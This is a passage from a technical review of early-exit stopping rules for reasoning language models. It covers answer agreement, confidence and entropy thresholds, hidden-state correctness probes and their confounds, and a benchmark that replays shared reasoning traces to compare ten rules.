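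The fallback in step 5 accounts for much of the saving. Most of the traces it stops would have ended in a wrong answer anyway, and they are largely the same traces that an abort monitor would target.

A model can also learn to stop early on its own. Min and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the 7-billion-parameter model with PUMA's stopping points. On three benchmarks, the trained model used 34.9% fewer tokens without a monitor, compared with 24.3% fewer for the model without this training under PUMA, at about the same accuracy.

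### Confidence instead of agreement

A monitor can also judge a single provisional answer by how sure the model is of it. Yang, Si and colleagues (2026) do this in *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models*, which introduces a method called DEER. It waits for a transition point, where the model turns to another line of thought, usually marked by the word "Wait". There it makes the model write a short trial answer and computes the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigned to its tokens:

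confidence = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*).

If the model's confidence, measured as the mean probability of the tokens in its trial answer, exceeds a threshold, the reasoning ends. Otherwise the trial answer is discarded and the model continues reasoning. *DoubtLess* (2026) reports a threshold of 0.95 and a limit of 20 tokens per trial in mathematics. In a long answer, the mean can stay high even when one token is doubtful. If nine of ten tokens are certain and the tenth has a probability of only 0.65, the confidence is 0.96, which is still above the threshold.

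A 2025 version of the DEER paper reports that the method shortened reasoning by 19.1% to 80.1% on average across 11 models and raised accuracy by 0.3% to 5.0%. The savings are smaller for some newer models, such as Qwen3-32B, for which they ranged from 9% to 22% on four mathematics sets with nearly unchanged accuracy. The Qwen3 models tend to be overconfident in their trial answers, so DEER also requires the model to write its end-of-reasoning marker after the trial. In *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026), a rule based only on this marker was more accurate on MATH-500 than one based only on confidence.

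DEER did much better than agreement in the experiments of Mo and colleagues. With a threshold of 0.995, it saved 28.2% of the tokens and lost 0.33 points of accuracy, well within the limits that all 3,520 agreement rules had failed to meet. At 0.95, it lost 5.9 points. The advantage came mostly from using confidence as the signal rather than from waiting for a transition point. When Mo and colleagues checked for agreement at DEER's transition points, saving 10% of the tokens lowered accuracy by 3.8 points, whereas checking confidence at regular intervals saved as much with no loss of accuracy.

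Confident answers can still be wrong. When Min and colleagues applied a confidence threshold of 0.95 at every reasoning step, the first answer that passed was wrong 44% of the time, compared with 64% for the first run of three matching answers. Many of those problems were beyond the model, but the full trace would have reached the right answer in 42% of the wrong confidence stops and 55% of the wrong agreement stops. Repeated trials can also use more tokens than they save. On a set of hard science questions, DEER made one 8-billion-parameter model use about four times its normal number.

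Other rules use entropy measured over the possible answers instead of the next token. The monitor in *HALT-CoT* (Laaouach, 2025) computes this entropy after each reasoning step and stops the reasoning when it is below a threshold. For a question with four options, the entropy is 2 bits if all are equally likely and about 0.24 bits if one has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each. In the paper's tests on grade-school arithmetic and two sets of common-sense questions, five models wrote 15% to 30% fewer tokens with this rule and stayed within 0.4 points of their accuracy with full reasoning.

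These are easy tasks with short answers. *Think Just Enough* (2025) also points out that the threshold needs tuning for each dataset. Entropy can also dip briefly while a model is still uncertain, which triggers a false stop. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) therefore averages over intermediate answers and tests for a lasting change, with a provable limit on false alarms. Quamar and Areeb, in *Logit–Entropy Adaptive Stopping Heuristic for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested a rule that doesn't use provisional answers. It stopped when the entropy of the next token and the lead of the most likely token had both levelled off, and it did worse, keeping only about 85% of the original accuracy on grade-school arithmetic.

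### Stopping weak traces among many

*Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) uses a monitor to reduce the computation that self-consistency needs. The method scores each token by the average negative log-probability of the *n* most likely candidates at that position. A high score indicates confidence, because when one candidate has nearly all the probability, the others have large negative log-probabilities that raise the average. Three candidates at 97%, 2% and 1% give a score of 2.85, while three at 40%, 30% and 30% give 1.11. The method averages the scores over a group of neighbouring tokens, 2,048 in the original experiments, so that a single low-scoring token has little effect.

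The system first runs a few traces to completion and records the lowest group score in each. It sets a threshold that only the best 10% of these traces would pass, or the best 90% in a more lenient version. It then starts more traces and stops any whose group score falls below the threshold. The system takes a vote over the answers from the finished traces, giving more weight to the confident ones. It stops sampling when one answer has a large enough share of the vote or the budget runs out.

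Stopping a trace here is an abort, because its answer never enters the vote. In the strict version, about nine in ten traces like those in the first batch would fail the threshold, including many that would have been right. That false-positive rate would be far too high for a monitor of single attempts. Here a mistaken abort removes one vote, and the final answer suffers only if the remaining traces favour a wrong one. The main risk is that the model is confidently wrong about a problem, because the filter and the weighted vote then both work against the correct minority.

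### Long answers

All the agreement rules above depend on answers that are short and easy to compare, but in programming the answer is a whole program. *DoubtLess* gives a limit of 1,024 tokens for a DEER trial on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. That is about fifty times the limit in mathematics. If a model writes a 400-token program at each of 20 checks, the checks use 8,000 tokens, which could be as many as the reasoning uses.

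Comparing the programs is also harder. Programs that behave identically can differ in every line, so comparing their text would miss real agreement. Running them on tests takes time and requires suitable tests. Certaindex groups open-ended answers with a small model that measures their similarity, but programs that differ by only one character can behave differently. Nguyen and colleagues, who compared ten stopping rules on the same traces, note that some provisional answers run to thousands of tokens or cannot be compared directly.

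In Min and colleagues' tests on LiveCodeBench, Dynasor tripled the token use of the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and lowered its accuracy from 51.8% to 43.0%. PUMA, which prompts the model for a program only when the reasoning has become redundant, saved 19% of the tokens and lowered accuracy by 1.5 points. Min and colleagues had to raise PUMA's similarity threshold from 0.35 to 0.50 for code.

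## Probes that read correctness from hidden states

Every check for agreement uses extra tokens, because the model has to write out an answer. A monitor can avoid this by reading the model's internal activations. For each token, every layer of a language model computes a long list of numbers, called a *hidden state*, and passes it to the next layer. A *probe* is a small classifier that takes a hidden state as input and outputs a probability, for instance that the model's latest answer is correct. The model computes its hidden states anyway, so a probe adds no tokens and very little computation.

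Only someone who runs the model can use a probe. Anyone can read the hidden states of a model with open weights, and a company can read those of its own closed models, but customers who use a model through a company's interface normally receive only text. Hidden states also differ between models, so each new model needs its own probe, trained on labelled traces from that model.

### Training a probe on intermediate answers

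In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained probes for six open reasoning models, five of them distilled from DeepSeek-R1. A reasoning model often reaches an answer and then tries again, so one trace may contain several answers to the same problem. The researchers used each answer as a training example.

1. Split the trace into paragraphs at its blank lines.
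2. Start a new chunk at each paragraph that contains "wait", "alternatively", "double-check" or a similar phrase.
3. Have another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, find the answer in each chunk, if there is one, and compare it with the true answer. The label *y* is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.
4. Merge any chunk without an answer into the nearest chunk that has one.
5. Take the last layer's hidden state at the last token of each chunk. Call it *e*.

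The probe is a network with two layers:

*p* = σ(ReLU(*e***W**₁ + **b**₁)**W**₂ + *b*₂).

The first layer combines the numbers in *e* into a smaller set, and ReLU replaces the negative ones with zero. The second layer combines the results into a single score, which σ converts to a probability between 0 and 1. Training minimises the loss

*L* = −(1/*N*) × Σ [*wα* *y*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ + (1 − *y*ᵢ) log(1 − *p*ᵢ)],

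where *w* is the ratio of wrong to correct answers in the training data and *α* is an adjustable factor. The weighting matters because most of the answers are correct. On MATH, a set of competition problems, 77% of the answers from an 8-billion-parameter model were right, so an unweighted probe could do fairly well by approving nearly everything. With *w* at about 0.3 and *α* at 1, the correct and the wrong answers count equally.

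Many of the probes ended up with only one layer. For each model and dataset, Zhang and colleagues tried 216 combinations of settings, a third of which had no middle layer. A probe without a middle layer is linear, meaning it computes a weighted sum of the numbers in *e* and converts the sum to a probability. They kept the smallest probe among the ten combinations that were most accurate on validation data, and it was linear in 15 of 24 cases. A weighted sum was therefore often nearly as good as anything else they tried, which suggests that whatever the probe detects lies roughly along one direction in the hidden states. This doesn't show that a linear probe was the best, because the selection procedure favored small probes.

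### Accuracy and savings

Two measures describe how well a probe works. *ROC-AUC* is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Expected calibration error* is the average gap between the predicted probability that an answer is correct and the observed share of correct answers at that prediction level. If 70% of the answers that score about 0.8 are correct, the gap at that level is 0.1.

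Zhang and colleagues report that the probes had a ROC-AUC above 0.7 on new problems from the dataset used to train them, although one of their tables gives 0.67 for a probe on logic puzzles. The best result was above 0.9, for a 32-billion-parameter model on AIME, but it is based on 104 answers to 25 problems. The calibration error was below 0.1 in 18 of the 24 cases and never above 0.14. Good calibration is of little use without a good ROC-AUC. If 77% of answers are correct, a probe that scores every answer 0.77 is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell right answers from wrong ones.

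Overall accuracy can also be misleading. On AIME, the probe for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model classified 85% of the answers correctly, but only 37% of the answers it labelled correct were actually correct. Most of the answers were wrong, and most of the probe's accuracy came from labelling those as wrong.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to predict whether an answer would be correct before the model had written it, using the hidden states at the ends of earlier paragraphs in the same chunk. On MATH, accuracy was about 65% a tenth of the way through the chunk, 69% halfway and 74% just before the end, compared with a peak of 79%. These figures are weak evidence that the hidden states encode correctness in advance, because always predicting "correct" would probably have been right about 77% of the time.

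For early exit, the monitor scores each intermediate answer in turn and stops the model's reasoning at the first one that scores above a threshold. Zhang and colleagues tested this with the 8-billion-parameter model on MATH.

| Rule | Accuracy | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| No early exit | 88.6% | – |
| Stop at a score of 0.90 | 88.6% | 19% |
| Stop at a score of 0.85 | 88.2% | 24% |

The 24% saving comes with a 0.4-point loss of accuracy, or about two problems out of 500. A threshold of 0.80 gave 87.4% accuracy, while stopping every trace after a fixed number of answers gave about 82.5% for a similar number of tokens. These results come from trying various thresholds on the test problems, so an operator who has to fix one in advance may do slightly worse. A live monitor would also need to recognise when the model has reached an answer, which Gemini did here after the traces were finished.

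### Moving a probe to another dataset

An operator rarely knows what kind of problem will come next, so a probe should also work on problems unlike those it was trained on. The table shows how the probes for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model did on each dataset, with ROC-AUC first and calibration error in brackets. KnowLogic is a set of multiple-choice logic puzzles.

| Trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
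|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 (0.05) | 0.80 (0.08) | 0.69 (0.25) | 0.56 (0.10) |
| MATH | 0.83 (0.04) | 0.84 (0.03) | 0.76 (0.28) | 0.63 (0.08) |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 (0.17) | 0.74 (0.19) | 0.81 (0.31) | 0.67 (0.07) |

Probes trained on either GSM8K or MATH work almost as well on the other. However, the GSM8K probe's ROC-AUC falls to 0.56 on KnowLogic. Even a probe trained on KnowLogic reaches only 0.67, so the GSM8K probe keeps about a third of that probe's small advantage over chance. Transfer from KnowLogic to GSM8K works better, but Zhang and colleagues do not explain why.

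On AIME, the probe trained on MATH still has a ROC-AUC of 0.76, but its calibration error rises from 0.03 to 0.28, so its ranking of answers transfers better than its probabilities. Only 35% of this model's answers to older AIME problems were correct, compared with 77% on MATH, so the probe is probably overconfident on AIME. If it is, a monitor with a fixed threshold of 0.9 that was safe on MATH would accept many wrong answers on AIME.

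Transfer within mathematics can fail too. With another model, QwQ-32B, a probe trained on MATH had a ROC-AUC of only 0.55 on GSM8K.

### Predicting that the answer will not change

A monitor can save tokens without detecting whether an answer is right if it can predict that further reasoning won't change the answer. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained probes to make this prediction in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*.

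To find out when an answer becomes fixed, the researchers made the model give a provisional answer before any reasoning and again after each sentence of a finished trace. They then looked for the last point at which the answer changed.

Averaged over four kinds of task, Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, changed its answer on only 32% of queries and wrote another 760 tokens after the last change. It settled on an answer early far more often when choosing a software tool than when solving mathematics problems. Ignoring brief flips, its answer never changed in 98.8% of tool-selection cases, compared with 23.5% of mathematics problems. When Datta and colleagues removed all the reasoning, accuracy fell by 15 points on multiple-choice questions and by 60 points in mathematics.

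An answer that is fixed early may also be wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the model wrote half of its reasoning tokens after it last changed its answer, and it got 5.2% of the questions right. A forced answer that stays constant doesn't prove that the model has decided, since Mo and colleagues found that early forced answers often depend on how the model is asked for them.

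Datta and colleagues' linear probes estimate whether the last change has already happened. A task-specific probe is trained on one kind of task, while the generic probe is trained on all four together. For Qwen3-4B, the table compares these probes with a rule that stops at random, at settings where they save similar numbers of tokens.

| Task | Stopping rule | Tokens saved | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
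| Multiple choice | Task-specific probe | 37.6% | 1.4 points |
| Multiple choice | Generic probe | 41.5% | 2.0 points |
| Multiple choice | Random | 40.0% | 4.5 points |
| Mathematics | Task-specific probe | 41.2% | 2.6 points |
| Mathematics | Generic probe | 42.4% | 7.7 points |
| Mathematics | Random | 46.9% | 21.8 points |

Datta and colleagues conclude that the generic probe matches the specific ones and that a universal signal may govern when to stop. The generic probe looks worse in mathematics, but the losses imply a test set of only 78 problems, so the gap is four answers. More seriously, the generic probe's training data included examples of every task in the test. The experiment therefore shows only that one probe can work on several tasks it was trained on. Whether a probe would work on a new task remains untested here, and the results from KnowLogic are discouraging.

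### Correctness or difficulty?

A probe could achieve a high ROC-AUC by recognising hard problems, because wrong answers are more common on those. A high score therefore doesn't establish that the hidden states encode whether a particular answer is right.

This suspicion is strongest when a probe succeeds very early. In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, David (2025) trained a linear probe to predict whether Qwen3-8B would solve a problem from MATH. After only four tokens of reasoning, the probe had a ROC-AUC of 0.84. David took this as evidence that the model assesses its own chances early on, yet a model has hardly begun to reason after four tokens. Half of the problems were easy and half were hard, and the model solved 85.1% of the easy ones and 32.1% of the hard ones. Within each group, the ROC-AUC after four tokens was lower, at 0.77 for the easy problems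 and 0.72 for the hard ones.

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, shows how much difficulty can contribute. ROC-AUC compares pairs of attempts, one right and one wrong. Some pairs come from the same problem and the rest from different problems. If *λ* is the share of pairs from the same problem, then

AUC(pooled) = *λ* × AUC(within) + (1 − *λ*) × AUC(between).

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at each of two problems, and gets nine right on the easy one and one right on the hard one. Pairing each correct attempt with each incorrect attempt gives 100 pairs. A probe that gives every attempt at the easy problem the same high score, and every attempt at the hard problem the same low score, ranks 81 pairs correctly and one incorrectly. The other 18 are ties, because both attempts are at the same problem, and each tie counts as half. The pooled ROC-AUC is therefore 0.90, but the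 ROC-AUC within each problem is 0.5 because the scores don't distinguish between attempts at the same problem.

The effect is just as strong in real data. Bulut predicted whether each of 192,315 DeepSeek-R1 solutions was correct from the model's other attempts at the same problem, without reading the solution itself, and got a ROC-AUC of 0.873. Bulut then rebuilt David's probe with a distilled 7-billion-parameter model and 256 attempts per problem. After four tokens, the probe scored 0.849 across all problems pooled together, close to the original. It scored 0.496, which is chance, when ranking right and wrong attempts at the same problem. A probe built for comparisons within a problem reached 0.556 after 32 tokens, but most of the signal came from a few problems that the model rarely failed.

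Similar drops appear later in the reasoning. In *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) sampled 32 traces per question from four models and trained probes on the hidden states at the ends of reasoning steps. Average scores on three benchmarks were 0.66 to 0.72 across questions but 0.51 to 0.55 within questions. For one of the four models, the distilled Llama model from the transfer table above, the score fell from 0.65 to 0.51 on MATH but only from 0.63 to 0.62 on GSM8K.

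None of this directly refutes Zhang and colleagues. Their probe reads the hidden state just after the model has reached an answer and predicts whether that answer is right, which is easier than predicting the outcome of the whole trace from earlier states, as the other probes do. Bulut still predicts that Zhang and colleagues' results would be substantially weaker in a comparison within problems.

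Some evidence also suggests that probes detect more than question difficulty. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, studied a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its layers four times for each token. On a synthetic logic task, a probe read the hidden states from the first 48 tokens of traces that had not yet stated an answer. It scored the right attempt above a wrong attempt at the same question 74% of the time, but the test had only 73 such pairs. The result on GSM8K was unclear. A language model fine-tuned to read the same 48 tokens did about as well, so much of the information was in the visible text.

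Kirin also found a flaw in an earlier version of the test, which read everything before the line with the final answer. In 56% of one set of responses, the model had stated the correct conclusion before that line, so the probe may have been checking an answer instead of predicting one.

A probe that mainly reads difficulty can still be useful for early exit, because it will stop sooner on easy problems, where stopping is usually safe. That could account for part of the savings that Zhang and colleagues report, since their comparison used the same fixed number of answers for easy and hard problems. For a monitor that aborts, reading difficulty is a serious defect. In the example of the two problems, the monitor would stop all ten attempts at the hard problem, including the one that was going to succeed. Restarting wouldn't help, because a new attempt at the same problem would get the same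 low score.

### Position and length

Hidden states also contain information about how far the reasoning has progressed. In *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025) divided mathematical traces into ten equal parts and trained linear probes to identify which part a token came from. The best probe for each of three small models was right 30% to 36% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The same probes' accuracy fell to between 13% and 25% on traces longer than 16,000 tokens, which were not in the training data.

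Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues point out that a probe could do this from the token's position and the usual length of a trace, so the result need not mean that a model tracks its progress towards a solution. Simple estimates from those two quantities were often competitive with their probes. Wrong traces also tend to be longer, so a correctness probe that can tell 12,000 tokens from 2,000 can partly predict failure without any information about the mathematics. If a probe relies on length in this way, a token counter would make part of the same prediction without access to the model.

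Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, measured how much a hidden-state probe adds to the visible signs of correctness in the text. They gave a simple classifier eleven features of the text, such as the number and length of sentences and how often the model checked its work or backtracked. This classifier predicted the correctness of finished traces with a ROC-AUC of 0.78 for a 4-billion-parameter model and 0.77 for an 8-billion-parameter one. The hidden-state probe reached 0.81 for both. The difference was real but smaller than the 0.05 they had required in advance.

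They also asked which failures the probe catches. They let the model continue many times from different points in each failed trace, then sorted the failures into three groups: problems the model almost never solves, traces that became hopeless at a particular step, and traces that could have succeeded right up to the end. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the probe gave at least even odds of success to 81% of the traces that had become hopeless along the way and 47% of those that could still have succeeded. Restarting is most promising for these two groups, because both began with a reasonable chance of success, but the probe misses many of them. A probe with a different training design ranked the two groups in the opposite order, so the scores depend on how the probe is trained as well as on the model's hidden states.

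A monitor that goes back to an earlier point would benefit most from knowing where the trace became hopeless. No single probe that Subhnil and colleagues tried located this step better than always guessing the same fraction of the way through the trace. The step typically came 70% to 75% of the way through, whereas Zhu and colleagues found most first errors within the first 30%. The models and problems differ, but the two findings are compatible because a model can often recover from an error for some time after making it. Subhnil and colleagues caution that their labels may be too noisy to reveal a better probe, and that for about half of the traces they read the final step's hidden state from too early a position.

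### Controls for a correctness probe

To show that a probe detects correctness, an experiment has to rule out each of these shortcuts.

- Difficulty: compare right and wrong answers to the same problem, from several attempts.
- Position: compare answers that the model gave after about the same number of tokens. He and colleagues match traces by relative position instead, which works for analysis, but a live monitor can't know what fraction of a trace has passed.
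- Length: compare traces that ended at similar lengths, or check whether the probe adds anything to a rule based on the token count.
- Visible text: compare the probe with a classifier that reads only the trace, including whether the model has already repeated or confirmed its answer.

Comparing a wrong and a right answer within a single trace controls for difficulty but not for position, since a model that corrects itself gives the wrong answer first. Testing the probe of Zhang and colleagues would therefore require several traces per problem, with right and wrong answers matched by token count. If the probe still ranked the right answers higher, and did so better than a classifier that reads the text, there would be a good case for using hidden states to stop individual attempts.

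## Ten stopping rules compared on the same reasoning traces

Developers usually test their stopping rules on models and problems they chose themselves and count tokens in different ways, so their results are hard to compare. Nguyen and colleagues therefore ran ten early-exit rules on the same recorded traces. They used five open models: Gemma 4 E4B, Qwen3.5-4B, Qwen3.5-9B, R1-Qwen3-8B (a distilled DeepSeek model) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Five of the eight benchmarks cover mathematics, science and other academic subjects, and one, LiveCodeBench, covers programming. The other two test factual accuracy, TruthfulQA with questions about common misconceptions and HaluEval with answers that the model must check for made-up information.

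### One trace for every rule

The comparison works by replay.

1. Let the model reason once about each question, and record the trace.
2. Play the trace back. At each checkpoint, close the reasoning and have the model begin a provisional answer of up to 20 tokens, or 100 for code.
3. Show every rule that checks at this point the same prefix, with as much of the provisional answer as the rule needs. Rules based on hidden states read those instead.
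4. When a rule decides to stop, have the model write a complete answer from that prefix, and score it.
5. If a rule never stops, give it the answer from full reasoning.

Two runs of one model on the same problem can differ a lot, and replaying the same traces for every rule removes this variation from the comparison. Replay gives the same stopping decisions as live use as long as the rule doesn't alter the reasoning, so Nguyen and colleagues left out methods that suppress words such as "Wait".

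The token count for each rule includes the reasoning up to the stop, the final answer, and every token the model writes for the checks. Leaving out the checks can make a rule appear to save tokens when it actually uses more. *The Detection-Extraction Gap* (2026) describes a method that confirms an early answer by sampling several continuations in parallel. The user gets an answer sooner, but the model writes three to five times as many tokens in total.

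### The hindsight oracle and TITE

To estimate what a perfect rule could achieve, Nguyen and colleagues cut each trace at twelve lengths between 512 and 32,768 tokens and collected an answer at each. Their *hindsight oracle* picks the shortest length that gives a correct answer. No real monitor can do this, because it requires knowing the correct answer.

The oracle is more accurate than full reasoning and uses fewer tokens. On the factuality benchmarks, it raises R1-Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 0.540 to 0.730. Some of this gain is luck, since the oracle gets up to twelve attempts at each question and needs only one to succeed. If a model had an independent 10% chance of guessing right at each of twelve lengths, the oracle would solve 72% of the questions. Answers from the same trace are far from independent, so the real effect of luck is smaller, but no stopping rule could capture that part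 of the gain.

*Target-Integrated Token Efficiency* (TITE) compares a rule's costs with the oracle's at many levels of accuracy. Let *a*₀ be the accuracy without reasoning and *a*ₕ the oracle's accuracy. For each *q* between 0 and 1, the target is

*a*(*q*) = *a*₀ + *q*(*a*ₕ − *a*₀).

Let *C*(*q*) be the lowest cost limit at which the rule's correct answers within that limit make up a share *a*(*q*) of all questions, and let *C*ₕ(*q*) be the same for the oracle. The efficiency at this target is

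*e*(*q*) = min(1, *C*ₕ(*q*) / *C*(*q*)),

or 0 if the rule never reaches the target. TITE is the average of *e*(*q*) over 1,000 evenly spaced values of *q*, so a rule that matched the oracle throughout would score 1.

Suppose the model gets four of ten questions right without reasoning, the oracle gets eight and a stopping rule gets seven. The accuracy targets run from 40% to 80%, and each additional correct answer covers a quarter of that range. With the correct answers ordered from least to most reasoning, the figures below are the amounts of reasoning used for the fifth, the sixth, and so on.

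| Correct answers needed | Oracle's cost in tokens | Rule's cost in tokens | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 1,500 | 3,000 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 2,000 | 8,000 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 4,000 | Never reached | 0 |

The rule's TITE is the average of the last column, 0.31.

TITE counts only the tokens used on correct answers, so a rule's score doesn't depend on how many tokens it uses on questions it gets wrong, and stopping early on hopeless questions doesn't help. A rule can also outscore others despite losing many correct answers. On mathematics and science with Gemma, a vote between two of the rules had the highest TITE, 0.406, but cut accuracy from 0.604 to 0.458. DEER, which stops when the model is confident in a trial answer, kept accuracy at 0.573 but scored only 0.331.

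### Results by type of task

The table shows the accuracy of gpt-oss-20b on all three types of task, with TITE for mathematics and science only.

| Rule | Signal | Mathematics and science | TITE | Coding | Factuality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | The correct answer | 0.894 | – | 0.624 | 0.703 |
| Full reasoning | – | 0.824 | – | 0.510 | 0.611 |
| No reasoning | – | 0.381 | – | 0.385 | 0.536 |
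| Statistical Early Exit | Signs of uncertainty in the trace | 0.824 | 0.191 | 0.514 | 0.609 |
| PUMA | Redundant steps, then agreement and confidence | 0.799 | 0.278 | – | 0.605 |
| DEER | Confidence in a trial answer | 0.773 | 0.381 | 0.528 | 0.594 |
| EntroCut | Entropy | 0.773 | 0.380 | 0.478 | 0.595 |
| Answer Convergence | Agreement of ten answers | 0.741 | 0.289 | – | 0.609 |
| Dynasor | Agreement among the last five answers | 0.709 | 0.286 | – | 0.610 |
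| DTSR-1 | The model's rating of whether it has reasoned enough | 0.704 | 0.281 | 0.464 | 0.600 |
| Thought Calibration | Hidden states | 0.661 | 0.216 | 0.458 | 0.602 |
| CoDE-Stop | Changes in confidence | 0.601 | 0.254 | 0.424 | 0.593 |
| TERMINATOR | Hidden states | 0.450 | 0.089 | 0.410 | 0.549 |

Statistical Early Exit preserved accuracy mainly because it saved few tokens. Its TITE can therefore roughly stand in for that of full reasoning, which Nguyen and colleagues do not report. By this comparison, DEER and EntroCut were about twice as efficient as full reasoning on mathematics and science, and TERMINATOR was less than half as efficient. With Gemma, however, Statistical Early Exit had the highest TITE of the ten rules, so the rules that intervened more brought no clear benefit.

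Code is harder to judge from a short provisional answer. The first 20 tokens of a program are mostly imports and function declarations, which a model can write confidently before it has solved the problem. Nguyen and colleagues therefore allowed 100 tokens for each provisional answer and slightly lowered the rules' thresholds. They left out the three rules that compare whole answers, because writing a program at every check would take too much computation. With Qwen3.5-9B, DEER still lowered coding accuracy from 0.530 to 0.445. DTSR-1 lowered it to 0.342, below the 0.356 the model scored without reasoning.

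On factuality, reasoning raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-4B only from 0.524 to 0.569, and seven of the ten rules left the model less accurate than it was without reasoning. DEER scored 0.465 and EntroCut 0.459, and both used far more tokens than a direct answer. For this model, an operator would have done better to turn reasoning off than to interrupt it.

### When a right answer turns wrong

Several early-exit methods assume that correctness is *monotone*, meaning that once a model can give the right answer, it can still do so later in the trace. Under that assumption, stopping late wastes tokens but never turns a right answer into a wrong one. Developers can find the earliest point in a trace where the model can answer correctly and train a probe to treat every later point as safe to stop at. If right answers can turn wrong, some of those training labels are false, and a rule that waits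 for more confirmation may stop only after the model's answer has become wrong.

Nguyen and colleagues found that once R1-Qwen3-8B had given a correct answer on HaluEval, 20.59% of its later answers were wrong. For the same model, the share was 17.90% in coding and under 2% on two sets of competition mathematics. These figures don't measure how often a model finishes with a wrong answer after giving a correct one, because a trace that is wrong at one stop may recover before the end.

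They also tested whether sampling noise could explain the reversals. They stopped traces at random points and sampled eight answers at each. For every pair of points, they measured how far accuracy fell from the earlier to the later one, counting any rise as zero. After subtracting the falls expected from noise, they found an average fall of 1.17 percentage points. The largest figure was 3.56 points, for gpt-oss-20b on TruthfulQA. Correctness is therefore not strictly monotone, but the systematic part of the effect is much smaller than it appears from the 20.59%.

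Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, measured what a model loses by reasoning to the end. They define *π* as the probability that an answer forced now is correct, and *Φ* as the probability that the final answer will be correct if the model continues. Stopping raises accuracy only when *π* > *Φ*. A probe that predicts the outcome of the whole trace estimates only *Φ*, so it can't show whether stopping would help. If *Φ* is 50%, stopping helps when *π* is 75% and hurts when *π* is 25%.

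In one test, a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model continued reasoning four times from each of 379 points where it already had a correct answer to a MATH-500 problem. Continuing lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average. At 348 of the 379 points, all four continuations kept the right answer, so the losses came from a small number of problems. An oracle that stopped each trace at its best checkpoint gained only 1.8 percentage points over full reasoning with this model and 2.5 with a 7-billion-parameter one. In mathematics, early exit can therefore improve accuracy only slightly, and its main benefit is saving tokens.

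The losses look larger on multiple-choice questions. *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues, 2026) compared models' answers before any reasoning with their final answers. Answers went from right to wrong on 7% to 11% of questions in GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and on 4% to 5% in MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects. But GPQA questions have four options, so some of the abandoned right answers were probably lucky guesses.

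Luck matters even more in *Thinking Past the Answer*, where an oracle that stopped at the first correct answer raised a Qwen3 model's accuracy on GPQA from 55.8% to 77.9%. The oracle could stop after any step, and the traces averaged about 125 steps, so it had many chances to catch a lucky guess. The paper argues that guessing isn't the explanation because, in tests with images, models lost a correct answer on 24% of the free-form questions they had solved, compared with 11% of the multiple-choice ones. Guesses are less likely to succeed on free-form questions, so luck can't easily account for that difference. Stopping after five unchanged answers lowered accuracy from 66.5% to 64.3%.

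A graph that shows accuracy falling as reasoning gets longer can also mislead, because accuracy among unfinished traces can drop when correct traces finish and are no longer counted. Suppose four traces are running and three have the right answer. If two of those three finish, accuracy among the traces still running drops from 75% to 50%, although no answer has changed. In Zhou and colleagues' data for the smaller model, accuracy among unfinished traces fell by 8.3 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. The traces that kept running improved, which added 8.5 points, but losing the finished traces, most of which were correct, subtracted 16.8.

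### Exit traps

Nguyen and colleagues sort failed stops into three "exit traps".

- Exit too early: the rule stops before the model has a reliable answer.
- Reasoning collapse: the rule passes a point where the answer was right, and the answer then turns wrong and doesn't recover at any later checkpoint.
- Noisy: the answer switches between right and wrong at least ten times within 32 consecutive checkpoints.

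Exiting too early caused most failures, particularly for TERMINATOR, Thought Calibration, Dynasor and CoDE-Stop. Collapsing and noisy traces were less common, but the rules often failed on them.

In one collapse, gpt-oss-20b was answering a TruthfulQA question and at first considered both A and B correct. It then thought of a possible exception for trade secrets, rejected A and settled on B. Accuracy at later stopping points fell and didn't recover.

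Nguyen and colleagues examined 14 collapsing traces with help from another model. The written reasoning clearly moved away from its earlier answer in only four, kept the same answer in seven, and was unclear in three. In the noisy traces, the written answer stayed the same in 23 of 56 reversals. The sample is small, but it suggests that some of the instability comes from forcing an answer rather than from the reasoning.

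An experiment by Zhou and colleagues supports this. At 90 points where the model had the right answer, they inserted a false hint that it had made an error and that a different answer was correct. When forced to answer immediately afterwards, the model was correct only 32.2% of the time. When it continued reasoning instead, it ended with the right answer 93.6% of the time, compared with 94.4% without the hint. A monitor that aborted whenever the forced answer looked wrong would have discarded mostly good runs.

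### Reasoning and justification after a forced stop

A model can keep reasoning after the marker that is meant to end its reasoning. Qwen3.5-4B seemed to do this inside its answer in nearly 50% of early exits, Gemma in about 20% of the earliest exits and almost never in later ones, and gpt-oss-20b hardly at all. Nguyen and colleagues detected this by searching the answers for reasoning markers and for words such as "wait", "hmm" and "actually". An ordinary answer can contain "actually", so the rates may be somewhat too high.

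If the model keeps reasoning in its answer after an early exit, the exit saves fewer tokens than its position suggests. The model may also fail to finish the answer, because Nguyen and colleagues limited final answers to 2,048 tokens. This could be one reason Qwen3.5-4B did so badly on factuality, though they didn't test the connection.

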